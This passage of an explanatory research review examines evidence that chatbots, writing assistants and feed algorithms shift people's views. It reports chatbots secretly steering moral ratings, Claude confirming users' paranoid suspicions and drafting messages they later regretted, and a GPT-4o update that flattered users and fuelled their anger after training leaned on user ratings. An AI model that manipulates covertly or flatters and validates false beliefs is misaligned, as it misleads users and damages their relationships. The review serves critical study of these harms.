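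These were changes in belief that responded to evidence. Later corrections reversed the effect of the misleading conversations, but they might not reverse Bob's new taste for conspiracy videos. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. The misleading conversations also had little effect on what participants were willing to share in mock social media posts, while conversations against a theory had a large positive effect on what they wrote.

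Biased AI can also shift judgments that involve no argument. In an experiment in Glickman and Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants looked at groups of 12 faces and said whether each group was more sad or more happy. They had a slight bias at first, which disappeared with practice. Then, on each of 300 trials, they gave their own answer before seeing a biased algorithm's answer. They changed their answer on about 33% of the trials where the algorithm disagreed with them and on 0.3% where it agreed. The answers they gave before seeing the algorithm's also became more biased. The researchers could measure this bias because they controlled which faces people saw.

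### Moral judgments two weeks after a conversation

Moral values have no such answer key, but researchers can record a person's judgment and see whether it changes. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) did this with 53 young adults recruited at the University of Hong Kong. Each participant read eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly or a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler. They rated how immoral each act was, from 1 to 9, and how much punishment it deserved.

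After each pair of ratings, the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes. For four scenarios, the chatbot discussed the act and secretly tried to move the rating. It raised mitigating factors, such as pressure on the wrongdoer, if the participant had rated the act above 5, and aggravating factors, such as lasting harm, if the rating was below 5. For the other four scenarios, a chatbot talked about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Participants then rated the act again, and 47 of them did so once more about two weeks later.

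| Average immorality rating | People | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot talked about something else | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The experiment compares each participant's later rating with their first, which the chatbot could not change. This comparison can show that a judgment shifted, but not that the shift was harmful, because nobody can say whether a severe judgment of a nepotistic manager is better than a mild one. The chatbot gave people reasons, as ordinary persuasion does, but hid its aim.

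The design has a serious weakness. Ratings are partly accidental, so someone who gives an unusually high or low score will probably give a less extreme one next time, a tendency called *regression to the mean*. The chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, so regression alone could have looked like successful persuasion.

To check for this, Teng and colleagues divided the scenarios without persuasion into those with high and low first ratings. Right after the conversations, only the ratings that the chatbot had targeted had changed, in both directions. This is reasonable evidence of an immediate effect, although the result for leniency was only just significant (p = 0.045). Two weeks later, high ratings had fallen even where the chatbot had never discussed the act. The ratings it had pushed down did not fall significantly further, which the researchers take as a sign of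 lasting persuasion. But this also means that the two sets of ratings had moved closer together. The researchers' check does not compare the total change since the first rating in each set, which would be the decisive comparison.

The overall measure of persuasion is inconclusive because it favors the persuasion condition. If a participant's rating drops from 8 to 7 by chance after the chatbot argued for leniency, the drop counts as persuasion of 0.125. In the condition without persuasion, the same drop counts as −0.125. Chance movements toward the middle therefore add up in the persuasion condition and partly cancel in the other. Even with this advantage, the result after two weeks was only marginally significant (p = 0.043).

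Randomly choosing the direction of each push would have avoided the problem, but the chatbot did that only when the first rating was exactly 5. A neutral discussion of the same acts would also have been a better comparison than one about cats and dogs, since five minutes of thinking about an act may change someone's view of it without any pressure. The sample was small, and the researchers chose acts that people in a pilot study had rated near the middle of the scale, so the results may not extend to firmly held values. Immediately after the conversations, judgments about punishment had moved only a little, and that overall effect was gone two weeks later.

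The evidence that participants failed to notice is weaker still. Teng and colleagues infer that they didn't notice because they found the two chatbots about equally likable and convincing. With 53 people, the lack of a significant difference doesn't establish that the ratings were the same. Someone can also notice that a chatbot is steering the conversation and like it anyway. The researchers could have learned more by asking participants what they thought the chatbot was trying to do and whether their own ratings had changed.

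### Suggestions that appear as people write

In a 2023 experiment led by the computer scientist Maurice Jakesch, writing with an assistant that favored one side of an issue shifted participants' opinions, and the researchers found a similar shift on a second topic. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reports that most participants did not notice the bias or realize that it was influencing them. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said that writing this way doesn't feel like persuasion, because people believe they are expressing their own thoughts with some help.

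Sterling Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues followed this up with *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, 2026). In two preregistered experiments, 2,582 people wrote about social issues, some of them with an assistant that suggested biased completions for their sentences. In a survey afterward, the attitudes reported by those who had used the assistant had moved toward its position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at roughly half a point on a 5-point scale and lists the death penalty and voting by felons among the topics.

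Participants' attitudes shifted even when they did not accept the suggested text. Perhaps reading a suggestion is enough to bring some considerations to mind and push others aside. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024), reports that most participants were unaware that the suggestions were biased. This is more direct evidence about whether people notice the influence than ratings of a chatbot's charm, but someone can be unaware that a suggestion is biased and still know that her opinion has changed.

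The researchers also warned participants about the bias before they wrote, or explained it afterward. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, neither measure reduced the shift, which surprised Williams-Ceci because similar measures can protect people against misinformation.

Warnings have worked better against chatbots that argue openly. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans each discussed an economic misconception they held with ChatGPT. A short warning that the model was biased against their political party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a brief general warning also helped.

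One possible explanation is that a warning gives people a reason to discount an argument, but an autocomplete suggestion doesn't look like an argument. A warning can also do damage, because it makes people more suspicious of a system whether or not its claims are true. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT was meant to correct a mistaken belief, so the people who resisted it were more likely to stay wrong.

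### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In the persuasion experiments described so far, the researchers made sure that people spent time on the topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) let participants decide whether to do so. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups in a preregistered experiment. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and people in one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

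Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one conversation of open persuasion moved them by 0.36. On a two-option question about the policy, these effects correspond to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points. The group that used only the unmodified chatbot provides a baseline without deliberate persuasion. As in the moral experiment, the comparison measures how far attitudes shifted, not whether the shift was harmful, since people can have good reasons to change their minds about economic policy.

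This result seems hard to reconcile with a half-point shift from a few autocomplete suggestions. Velez and colleagues argue that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger, because a chatbot outside the laboratory can't force anyone into a persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise argues that an AI may win a debate but can't make people listen. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, notes that AI has beaten skilled human persuaders mostly in contrived settings, and gives more weight to its apparently small effect elsewhere.

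If this is right, much of the difference comes from how often the covert chatbot had a chance to argue. The average of 0.034 presumably includes many people who seldom or never mentioned the policy. If covert persuasion worked as well as the open conversation on the people it reached, reaching about 9% of participants would produce the observed average, because 0.09 × 0.36 is about 0.03. The same average would result if it reached everyone but was about a tenth as strong. Someone who asked a chatbot about politics every day would have much more to worry about in the first case.

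The amount of argument matters too. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, ran experiments with 6,923 people and found that AI was more persuasive than people because it could deliver a lot of information quickly. After coaching, human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and keep its messages to human length. A covert chatbot is similarly limited, because a long case for a tax reform would look odd in a reply about a household budget. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) gives similar evidence. A model persuaded people when the researchers told it to argue for a side, but had no significant effect when it merely provided information.

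Some effects may also have faded before the researchers measured them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation about British politics remained a month later. Fading alone doesn't explain the gap, because if the effect of the open conversation faded at that rate, 0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations would be left, about four times the covert effect.

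Whether a chatbot hides its aim may matter less than how much attention people pay to the issue. The chatbot in the moral experiment hid its aim, but participants spent five minutes discussing the act they were about to rate, much as people do in an open conversation. Recognizing an attempt at persuasion evidently doesn't prevent it from working, since participants in the open political conversation could see that the chatbot was arguing with them and still shifted their views much more than people arguing with a covert one.

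The results on flattery are different because a sycophantic chatbot can flatter people on any topic, without arguing against what they already think. A man who asks whether he was right to shout at his brother chooses the subject, gives his own side and hopes for agreement. Eight weeks of rare arguments about economic policy are therefore weak evidence of how eight weeks of such answers would affect him.

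## Field experiments on social media feeds

Unlike a chatbot, which can argue about a political topic only when someone brings it up, a feed algorithm picks the subject every time someone opens the app. Several teams have changed the feeds of real users and then measured the users' political views. Most of these teams removed or weakened an algorithm that people were already using, and found that views stayed about the same. The algorithm could still have changed people's views before the experiment began, if those changes lasted until after it ended.

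### Why switching off is a weaker test

Suppose an algorithm has already shifted a group's views by an amount d, and a share f of that shift fades while the algorithm is off. An experiment that switches the algorithm off will then measure a change of −f × d. The table gives examples in standard deviations.

| Earlier shift (d) | Share that fades during the experiment (f) | Change after switching off |
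|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 0 |
| 0.20 | 100% | −0.20 |
| 0.20 | 10% | −0.02 |
| 0.20 | 0% | 0 |

The first and last rows give the same result, although the algorithm did nothing in one and permanently changed people in the other. The −0.02 would also be too small for most experiments to detect. Switching an algorithm *on* for people who have not been using it is a better test, because the difference between them and a comparison group is d, or as much of d as builds up during the experiment.

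### Seven weeks on X

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of experiment at once. In 2023 X, formerly Twitter, let users choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed reordered those posts, hid some, and added posts from accounts they didn't follow.

The researchers worked without X's cooperation. They recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had used the chronological feed before the study and 3,759 the algorithmic one. About 85% said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed.

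| At the end of the experiment | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican-aligned policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

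Switching the algorithm on made people who began on the chronological feed 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. It also made them 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Switching the algorithm off made no significant difference to any of these for people who began with it on.

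The four groups in the table look much alike, except for the one that stayed off the algorithmic feed throughout. We would expect this if the algorithm shifts people within weeks and the shift then lasts. This evidence is only suggestive, though, because the experiment randomized who switched feeds but not which feed people had used before.

The experiment also had more than enough people to detect a full reversal. Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current news. Switching it off moved them 0.017 in the same direction, and the reported p-value implies a range of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. If the algorithm had earlier shifted these users by 0.12 as well, at most about a quarter of that shift faded in seven weeks.

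Each comparison is with a randomly chosen group that kept its old feed. X's algorithm did not choose posts for the people who stayed on the chronological feed, so it could influence them only indirectly, for example by affecting what the people they followed wrote. But they were still using X, so they are not a baseline of people without the system. The researchers asked about policy and current events only at the end, so they can show that the groups came to differ but can't compare anyone's answers with what that person thought in July. The experiment also doesn't measure harm, because it sets no standard by which caring more about inflation is worse.

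Switching the algorithm on barely changed party loyalty or *affective polarization*, meaning hostility toward the other party. The researchers surveyed people on both before and after, and the combined measure changed by −0.004 standard deviations. Wellbeing didn't change significantly either. But the switch made people 5.2 points less likely to cut back on using X, so a company that measured only engagement would have counted it as a success.

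### What stays behind when the algorithm is off

Gauthier and colleagues gave some participants a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds, to find out why switching off the algorithm had so little effect. The algorithmic feed had fewer posts from news organizations than the chronological feed (11% versus 27%) and more from political activists (27% versus 22%). It also had more conservative posts (17.1% versus 14.6%) and more liberal ones (33.0% versus 32.0%).

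People who switched to the algorithm then began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts also appeared in their chronological feeds. By the end, the chronological feeds of people who had turned the algorithm on contained 9 percentage points more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched (interval 2.6 to 15.5). People who turned the algorithm off kept following much the same kinds of accounts, so an algorithm can still influence a feed after its user has turned it off.

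This explanation leaves open whether the lasting change is in the person or in the list of accounts she follows. She may now care more about immigration, and would continue to do so whatever accounts she followed. Or her views may depend on accounts she has never bothered to remove, and might drift back if someone cleared the list. Only the first would be a lasting induced preference shift in the full sense. The mechanism also seems too small to explain the whole asymmetry. By the researchers' classification, only about a tenth of the people on the algorithmic feed followed any conservative account, and the researchers write only that the mechanism helps explain the asymmetry.

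The experiment did not directly test whether the algorithm's effects persist after users return to a chronological feed, although Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026), a press summary, reports that they do. No participant switched the algorithm on and then off again. Those who switched it on changed their views, but they were still using it when they answered the final survey. The case for persistence depends on combining their results with those of other participants, who had used the algorithm beforehand and showed no change when they stopped.

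The people who began on the algorithmic feed may simply differ from those who began on the chronological one. The algorithmic feed was the default, and the 24% who began on the chronological feed had chosen it. They were somewhat older and better educated, and used X more for hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on these and similar characteristics and found the same asymmetry. They couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control, which might lead someone both to reject the default and to react more strongly when it returns. If so, the algorithm might never have affected the other 76%, and the last two columns of the table would show people who had always held those views.

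The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% interval is 0.7 to 8.7 points for policy priorities and 0.8 to 10.2 for the Trump investigations, so the true effects could be negligible or nearly twice as large as reported. The combined index gives stronger evidence of a change (p = 0.004). The change seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

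An opinion about a prosecutor's investigation mixes preferences with beliefs about what Trump did. Such opinions are not deep values, and they change with the news. But they affect how people vote, so a shift of a few points could affect whether voters freely consent to what a government does about platforms like X.

### The Facebook and Instagram experiments

The best-known evidence that feeds don't change political views comes from experiments that Meta and outside academics ran during the 2020 US election. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts.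 Their political knowledge, polarization and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

This experiment switched the algorithm off, and its result resembles what happened on X when people left the algorithmic feed. Removing the algorithm from participants' feeds didn't remove its influence. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, notes that participants' friends still had algorithmic feeds, which could affect what those friends posted and shared. Participants also spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, which have their own recommendation algorithms.

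Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, kept the algorithm but made it show fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's politics. Over three months, such posts fell from 54% to 36% of what participants saw. The experiment had 23,377 participants, enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on all eight main measures, and most estimates were within 0.03 of zero. In a third experiment, about 23,000 Facebook users saw no reshared posts for three months, again with no detectable effect on their opinions (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

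These results are strong evidence about what happens when a platform removes something. If Facebook's algorithm had shifted people as much as X's did, and the shift had faded completely within three months, the like-minded experiment would probably have detected it, but it would not have detected a shift that lasted.

Nyhan and colleagues chose to reduce like-minded content because increasing it raised more ethical concerns, and they warn that an increase might polarize people more than a reduction depolarizes them. They also write that their design can't capture the effects of earlier Facebook use. They checked whether results differed between newer and long-standing users and found no difference. But this check can't capture those effects either, because if years on Facebook had permanently changed the long-standing users, a different feed would have had no more effect on them than on anyone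 else.

Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether have had somewhat different results. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarization, and one from 2020 in which it reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, although that effect missed that study's own threshold for significance. Unlike switching to a chronological feed, deactivation cuts people off from the accounts they follow, so the difference in results is consistent with the idea that part of an algorithm's effect persists through those accounts.

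### Moving hostile posts up and down

Removing content from a feed can have a measurable effect if researchers choose the content carefully. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment from the summer of 2024 that used a browser extension to rearrange the algorithmic X feeds of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. A language model scored each political post for eight kinds of content, including partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and posts with at least four of them counted as hostile. After three days with no changes, the extension moved hostile posts down some participants' feeds and added them to others' for a week.

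The main outcome was how warmly people felt toward the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. The day after the experiment, people who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and people who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder. Both confidence intervals nearly reach zero (0.15 to 4.06 for the warming and −4.79 to −0.17 for the cooling). Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with about three years of change in American polarization. The comparison groups had ordinary X feeds, in which about a tenth of posts were hostile. The experiment therefore measures the effect of changing the feed, and can't show how people would have felt without X.

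The two effects are about equal, although they came from unequal changes in exposure. Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, of which roughly 17 would have been hostile in an unaltered feed. Pushing these posts down cut exposure by 91%, or about 15 posts a day, while adding more raised it by 23%, or about 4. Each added post may have had several times the effect of each one removed, an asymmetry like the one Nyhan and colleagues suspected on Facebook. The intervals are too wide to establish this, and the added posts all agreed with the participant's politics, which may have strengthened their effect.

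About 74% of participants said they had noticed no effect of the extension on their experience of X, and the rest guessed at changes that the researchers had not made. The question was about the experience of using X, so the answers don't show whether people noticed their feelings changing. Time on the site, reposts and likes did not differ significantly in either experiment. If X had made either change itself, it might not have learned from the statistics platforms usually watch that users were becoming more or less hostile to one another.

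The warming shows that these feelings can recover at least partly within a week, which is evidence against a permanent shift. It is consistent with the null result for polarization on X in 2023, because a chronological feed still includes hostile posts from accounts that people follow, and the extension moved those posts down the feed too. Anger and sadness changed while people scrolled but not in the survey afterward. Piccardi and colleagues did not test whether the change in warmth lasted longer than a day.

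### Twenty-three minutes of slanted videos

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed people slanted recommendations on a site they had built to resemble YouTube. Across four experiments, 8,883 people watched real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In the first three, they chose up to five videos from recommendations that were either balanced or slanted. When the recommendations were slanted, three of every four options took the same side as the video the person had just seen. The sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

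Compared with balanced recommendations, slanted ones lowered the share of liberal videos that conservatives chose by 12 percentage points and raised the share that liberals chose by 6 points. Political attitudes, which the researchers had recorded about a week earlier, barely changed. Nearly all the effects on attitudes were indistinguishable from zero, and the largest significant one was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the fourth experiment, the researchers showed some people increasingly extreme videos in a fixed order, to imitate the "rabbit hole" that critics of YouTube describe, and again found little effect.

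Moderates whose first video was liberal ended up with measurably different attitudes from those whose first video was conservative, so the videos themselves could persuade. The slant of the later recommendations added little, perhaps because people with balanced recommendations also picked videos they agreed with. This is fairly good evidence against the idea that one evening of slanted recommendations radicalizes most viewers. Liu and colleagues say it doesn't rule out effects from months or years of viewing, or effects on a small group of susceptible people.

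### Which experiments could have found a lasting shift

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | When they last measured views | Could it have found a lasting shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, switching on | Added the algorithm for 7 weeks | While it was still on | It could find a shift, but not show that the shift outlasts the algorithm |
| X, switching off | Removed the algorithm for 7 weeks | While it was still off | Only by failing to find a reversal of a shift known from elsewhere |
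| Facebook and Instagram | Removed the algorithm or some of its content for 3 months | During the election period | No, because a permanent shift and no shift look the same |
| Hostile posts on X | Added or removed posts for 1 week | The next day | No |
| YouTube-like site | Added slant for about 23 minutes | Immediately afterward | No |

The two halves of the X experiment come closest to a direct test, because the first suggests how large a shift to look for in the second. A direct test would recruit people who had never used the algorithm, record their views, switch it on for some of them, switch it off again, and survey everyone months later. Clearing the list of followed accounts for a random half of them would show whether any remaining shift was due to a change in the people themselves or to the accounts they still followed. Finding people who have never used such an algorithm gets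 harder each year.

### Changing people and pleasing them

None of these experiments shows an algorithm changing users' preferences to make them easier to satisfy. In a simulation, researchers can check for this by retraining the algorithm on users whose preferences never change, but nobody outside X can do that with X's algorithm.

The posts X's algorithm chose have a simpler explanation. They had an average of 13,212 likes, against 2,781 for those in the chronological feed, so they were likely to hold people's attention whether or not they changed anyone's mind. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggests that the change in attitudes may be a by-product of competition for attention. Gauthier and colleagues point out that the preferences of a platform's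 owner might also matter.

To support Russell's claim that algorithms make users more predictable, an experiment would have to show that people whose views shifted became easier to engage because of the shift. Researchers could test part of this by showing the same posts to people who had spent seven weeks on X's algorithm and people who had not, then comparing how well a fixed model predicted their clicks. Existing results are ambiguous. The shift on X seems to have been largest among people who already leaned conservative, which is roughly what Russell would predict, but people are also generally easier to persuade of things they are inclined to believe. Russell also expected users to become more extreme, but seven weeks of X's algorithm did not change their party loyalty or their hostility to the other side.

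## Records of chatbot use and the approval users gave

Chatbot users leave a fuller record than people who scroll through a feed. A company can analyze a whole conversation and, if the user clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, compare what the chatbot did with how the user judged it. These records can show whether approval drops when ordinary conversations go wrong, but without random assignment they can't prove that a chatbot changed anyone.

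Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, made this comparison for Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, which employed two of the four authors at the time. To estimate how common each problem is, they used a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations from the consumer website Claude.ai during one week in December 2025. To study what users approved of and how things changed over time, they used 563,612 Claude.ai conversations that users rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Rates from the two sets are not comparable, because users choose which conversations to rate and may mostly rate those that were unusually good or bad.

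### Distorted beliefs, judgments and actions

Sharma and colleagues ask whether a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not authentically their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. Their example is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland when it is home to endangered species. It might pressure her into ranking economic needs above nature, although she cares more about nature. Or she might have it write her public comment to save time, and submit text that doesn't express her position.

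Sharma and colleagues use "values" to mean principles that guide a person across many situations. A new taste for conspiracy videos is an induced preference shift, but it wouldn't count as a distorted value judgment unless it also affected those principles. Losing a skill doesn't count either if the person can still see the facts and act on their values, as when GPS replaces navigation by the stars.

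The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone valued, so they mostly measured the *potential* for distortion, or whether a conversation was the kind that could lead to it. They compare this to seeing a doctor, who controls a patient's treatment and much of what the patient understands about it. That creates potential for harm even if the doctor behaves perfectly. The potential for distorted beliefs depends on the chatbot's answers, such as whether they confirm a paranoid suspicion, while the potential for distorted value judgments and actions depends largely on how much the user delegates to the chatbot. A man who regularly has Claude write his messages to his girlfriend therefore counts as a case of potential distortion, even if every message expresses what he meant.

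*Actual* distortion requires signs in the conversation that this potential became real. For beliefs, the user must show that they accepted something false, for example by saying that the conversation convinced them or that they acted on the false belief. For value judgments and actions, the user must also express regret or discomfort and connect it to Claude's influence.

### How often it happened

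The table gives approximate rates in the random sample, partly from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| | Beliefs | Value judgments | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical severe case | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies invented facts | The user relies on Claude for moral judgment throughout | The user hands over many decisions in several parts of life |
| Mild potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 70 | 1 in 47 |
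| Moderate potential | 1 in 245 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 113 |
| Severe potential | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Signs of actual distortion | 1 in 2,100 | None found | 1 in 5,600 |

Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, roughly 5% of those about health or society, and under 1% of those about software. It was more common when users were in distress, emotionally attached to Claude, dependent on it or inclined to treat it as an authority. At the rate for beliefs, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 severe cases.

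Claude most often agreed enthusiastically with what users already suspected, for example that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them. It seldom made up facts. The users then built on each confirmation, and the potential for distortion grew over the course of most of these conversations. Users who wanted moral verdicts typically asked whether they were wrong or whether a partner was manipulative, and accepted the answer. Some users asked for romantic messages to send word for word, and Claude added instructions such as how many hours to wait before sending them.

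In one group of about 50 conversations with actual distortion, users had adopted elaborate conspiracy theories and acted on them by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages. Most still believed the theories. In another group of about 50, users had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached. Many immediately regretted it and made remarks summarized as "It wasn't me."

### How the researchers checked the classifiers

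Models rather than people read the conversations in the random sample. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, discarded those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the remaining 110,233. To check Opus, a person labeled 50 rated conversations for the three kinds of distortion and four risk factors. Opus gave the same label in 74% of these 350 judgments and was within one level in 96%. A one-level difference can matter because many of the study's results depend on the line between mild and moderate.

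Opus rated about 1,140 conversations, roughly 1% of those it assessed, as having severe potential for distorted beliefs. If it wrongly labeled 1% of conversations as severe, those mistakes could account for the whole figure, and a check on 50 conversations can't rule that out. Haiku's errors would make the rates too low. In a test on 5,000 rated conversations, it discarded about 12% of those that Opus would have flagged as moderate or severe. The rates are therefore better evidence of rough scale than of exact frequency.

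Beliefs are judged against the truth, which Claude can't change. But one Claude model was checking whether what other Claude models had written was true, so it could miss any error they all tend to make. It also had only the user's account to go on when deciding, for instance, whether a husband really was abusive.

For value judgments, the standard is the user's own values, which a conversation could have changed. Sharma and colleagues found no actual distortion of values in the random sample, but they warn that their method detects it only when users recognize it and say so in the same conversation. The method therefore misses a change that the user has fully accepted, because that user has nothing to regret. The classifier's instructions list clarity or relief about a new perspective as a sign of genuine moral growth. It often is, but a user converted to conspiracy theories might feel the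 same relief.

### What users rated highly

Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of rated conversations. The next table compares that average with the rate for conversations with each kind of distortion.

| | Beliefs | Value judgments | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential | Above average | Above average | Above average |
| Actual distortion | Above average | Well below average | Well below average |
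| Does the definition of actual distortion require regret? | No | Yes | Yes |

Conversations with the potential for distortion received higher user ratings than average in all three categories. The same pattern appeared in every subject area, so it doesn't arise just because people rate relationship advice more generously than computer code.

Users who had adopted false beliefs also gave above-average ratings. Most people who accept a false belief don't know it is false, so they have no reason to complain.

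The low ratings for distorted judgments and actions result partly from how the study defines these cases. Regret is part of the definition, and people who regret following a chatbot's advice can be expected to rate it badly. Someone who sent a cruel message that Claude had drafted, and was pleased with the result, would not count as a case, even if he would have been ashamed of it a year earlier. The ratings therefore do not by themselves show that users catch these problems once the consequences arrive, although Anthropic comes close to this reading when it reports that users tend to rate such conversations poorly after appearing to act on them.

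The result for value judgments is also less reliable than the others. While developing the classifiers, the researchers found a few real examples of distorted beliefs and actions to test them on, but none of distorted values. The low ratings in that category come from conversations flagged by a classifier they had never tested on a known case.

Prior trust could also explain the higher ratings, since people who already trust Claude may both hand over more decisions and click thumbs-up more often. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more cautious answer. The laboratory experiments on flattery make a causal link more plausible, because participants randomly assigned flattering replies gave higher ratings.

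The study mainly shows that users can approve of real conversations that mislead them. It doesn't establish that Claude changed what its users wanted, because it has no record of their preferences before they used Claude and no comparison group of people who didn't use it.

### Whether training would reward these conversations

Developers seldom train a chatbot directly on raw ratings. They often train it on scores from a *preference model*, which learns to predict which answers people prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations designed to lead a chatbot to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, and the researchers kept the 360 that seemed most likely to succeed. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 respond to each one 32 times, then checked whether the answers the preference model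 scored highest were more likely to encourage distortion.

Choosing the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger sets, which imitates stronger training, made little difference to the share of answers that encouraged distortion. The preference model therefore didn't favor distortion in the way the users' ratings suggest, but it didn't penalize it either.

Some of the answers that counted as encouraging distortion look harmless. In one prompt, a tired user with a report due hasn't eaten by early afternoon and asks the chatbot to "just decide for me." The preference model gave 0.838 to an answer that told the user to eat and then work for 45 minutes, and −0.139 to one that offered similar advice but left the decision to the user. Many people would also prefer the first answer, and being told to have lunch barely reduces the user's autonomy. Sharma and colleagues also found that the model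 grading the answers sometimes treated similar ones differently for no apparent reason.

### Why the rate rose during 2025

Among the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The share of thumbs-ups also rose, from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. Both trends could be real, because Claude may have become much better at most tasks while a small share of conversations became riskier.

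The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it was gradual, and a change in the models alone should have produced a sudden jump. Anthropic also reports that sycophancy has declined with each generation of its models, which makes increased flattery a less likely explanation for the rise.

Rated conversations also shifted toward mental health and relationships. This explains only part of the rise, because the rate also increased within the riskiest subjects. Users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles as they got used to Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started rating conversations. As Claude improved, people may also have had fewer failed coding tasks to rate, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample. Sharma and colleagues can't separate these explanations and think several probably contributed.

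They also looked for signs that risky conversations attract users. In months when mental health made up a larger share of the rated conversations, the rate of potential distortion in that subject was also higher (a correlation of 0.92). But two things that rise over a year will correlate whatever the cause. The researchers add that the pattern could appear even if users disliked distortion in every subject, as long as they disliked it less in some than in others.

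### An update that its test users liked

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it had offered in ChatGPT since May 2024. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company gave user ratings a larger role in training this update, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

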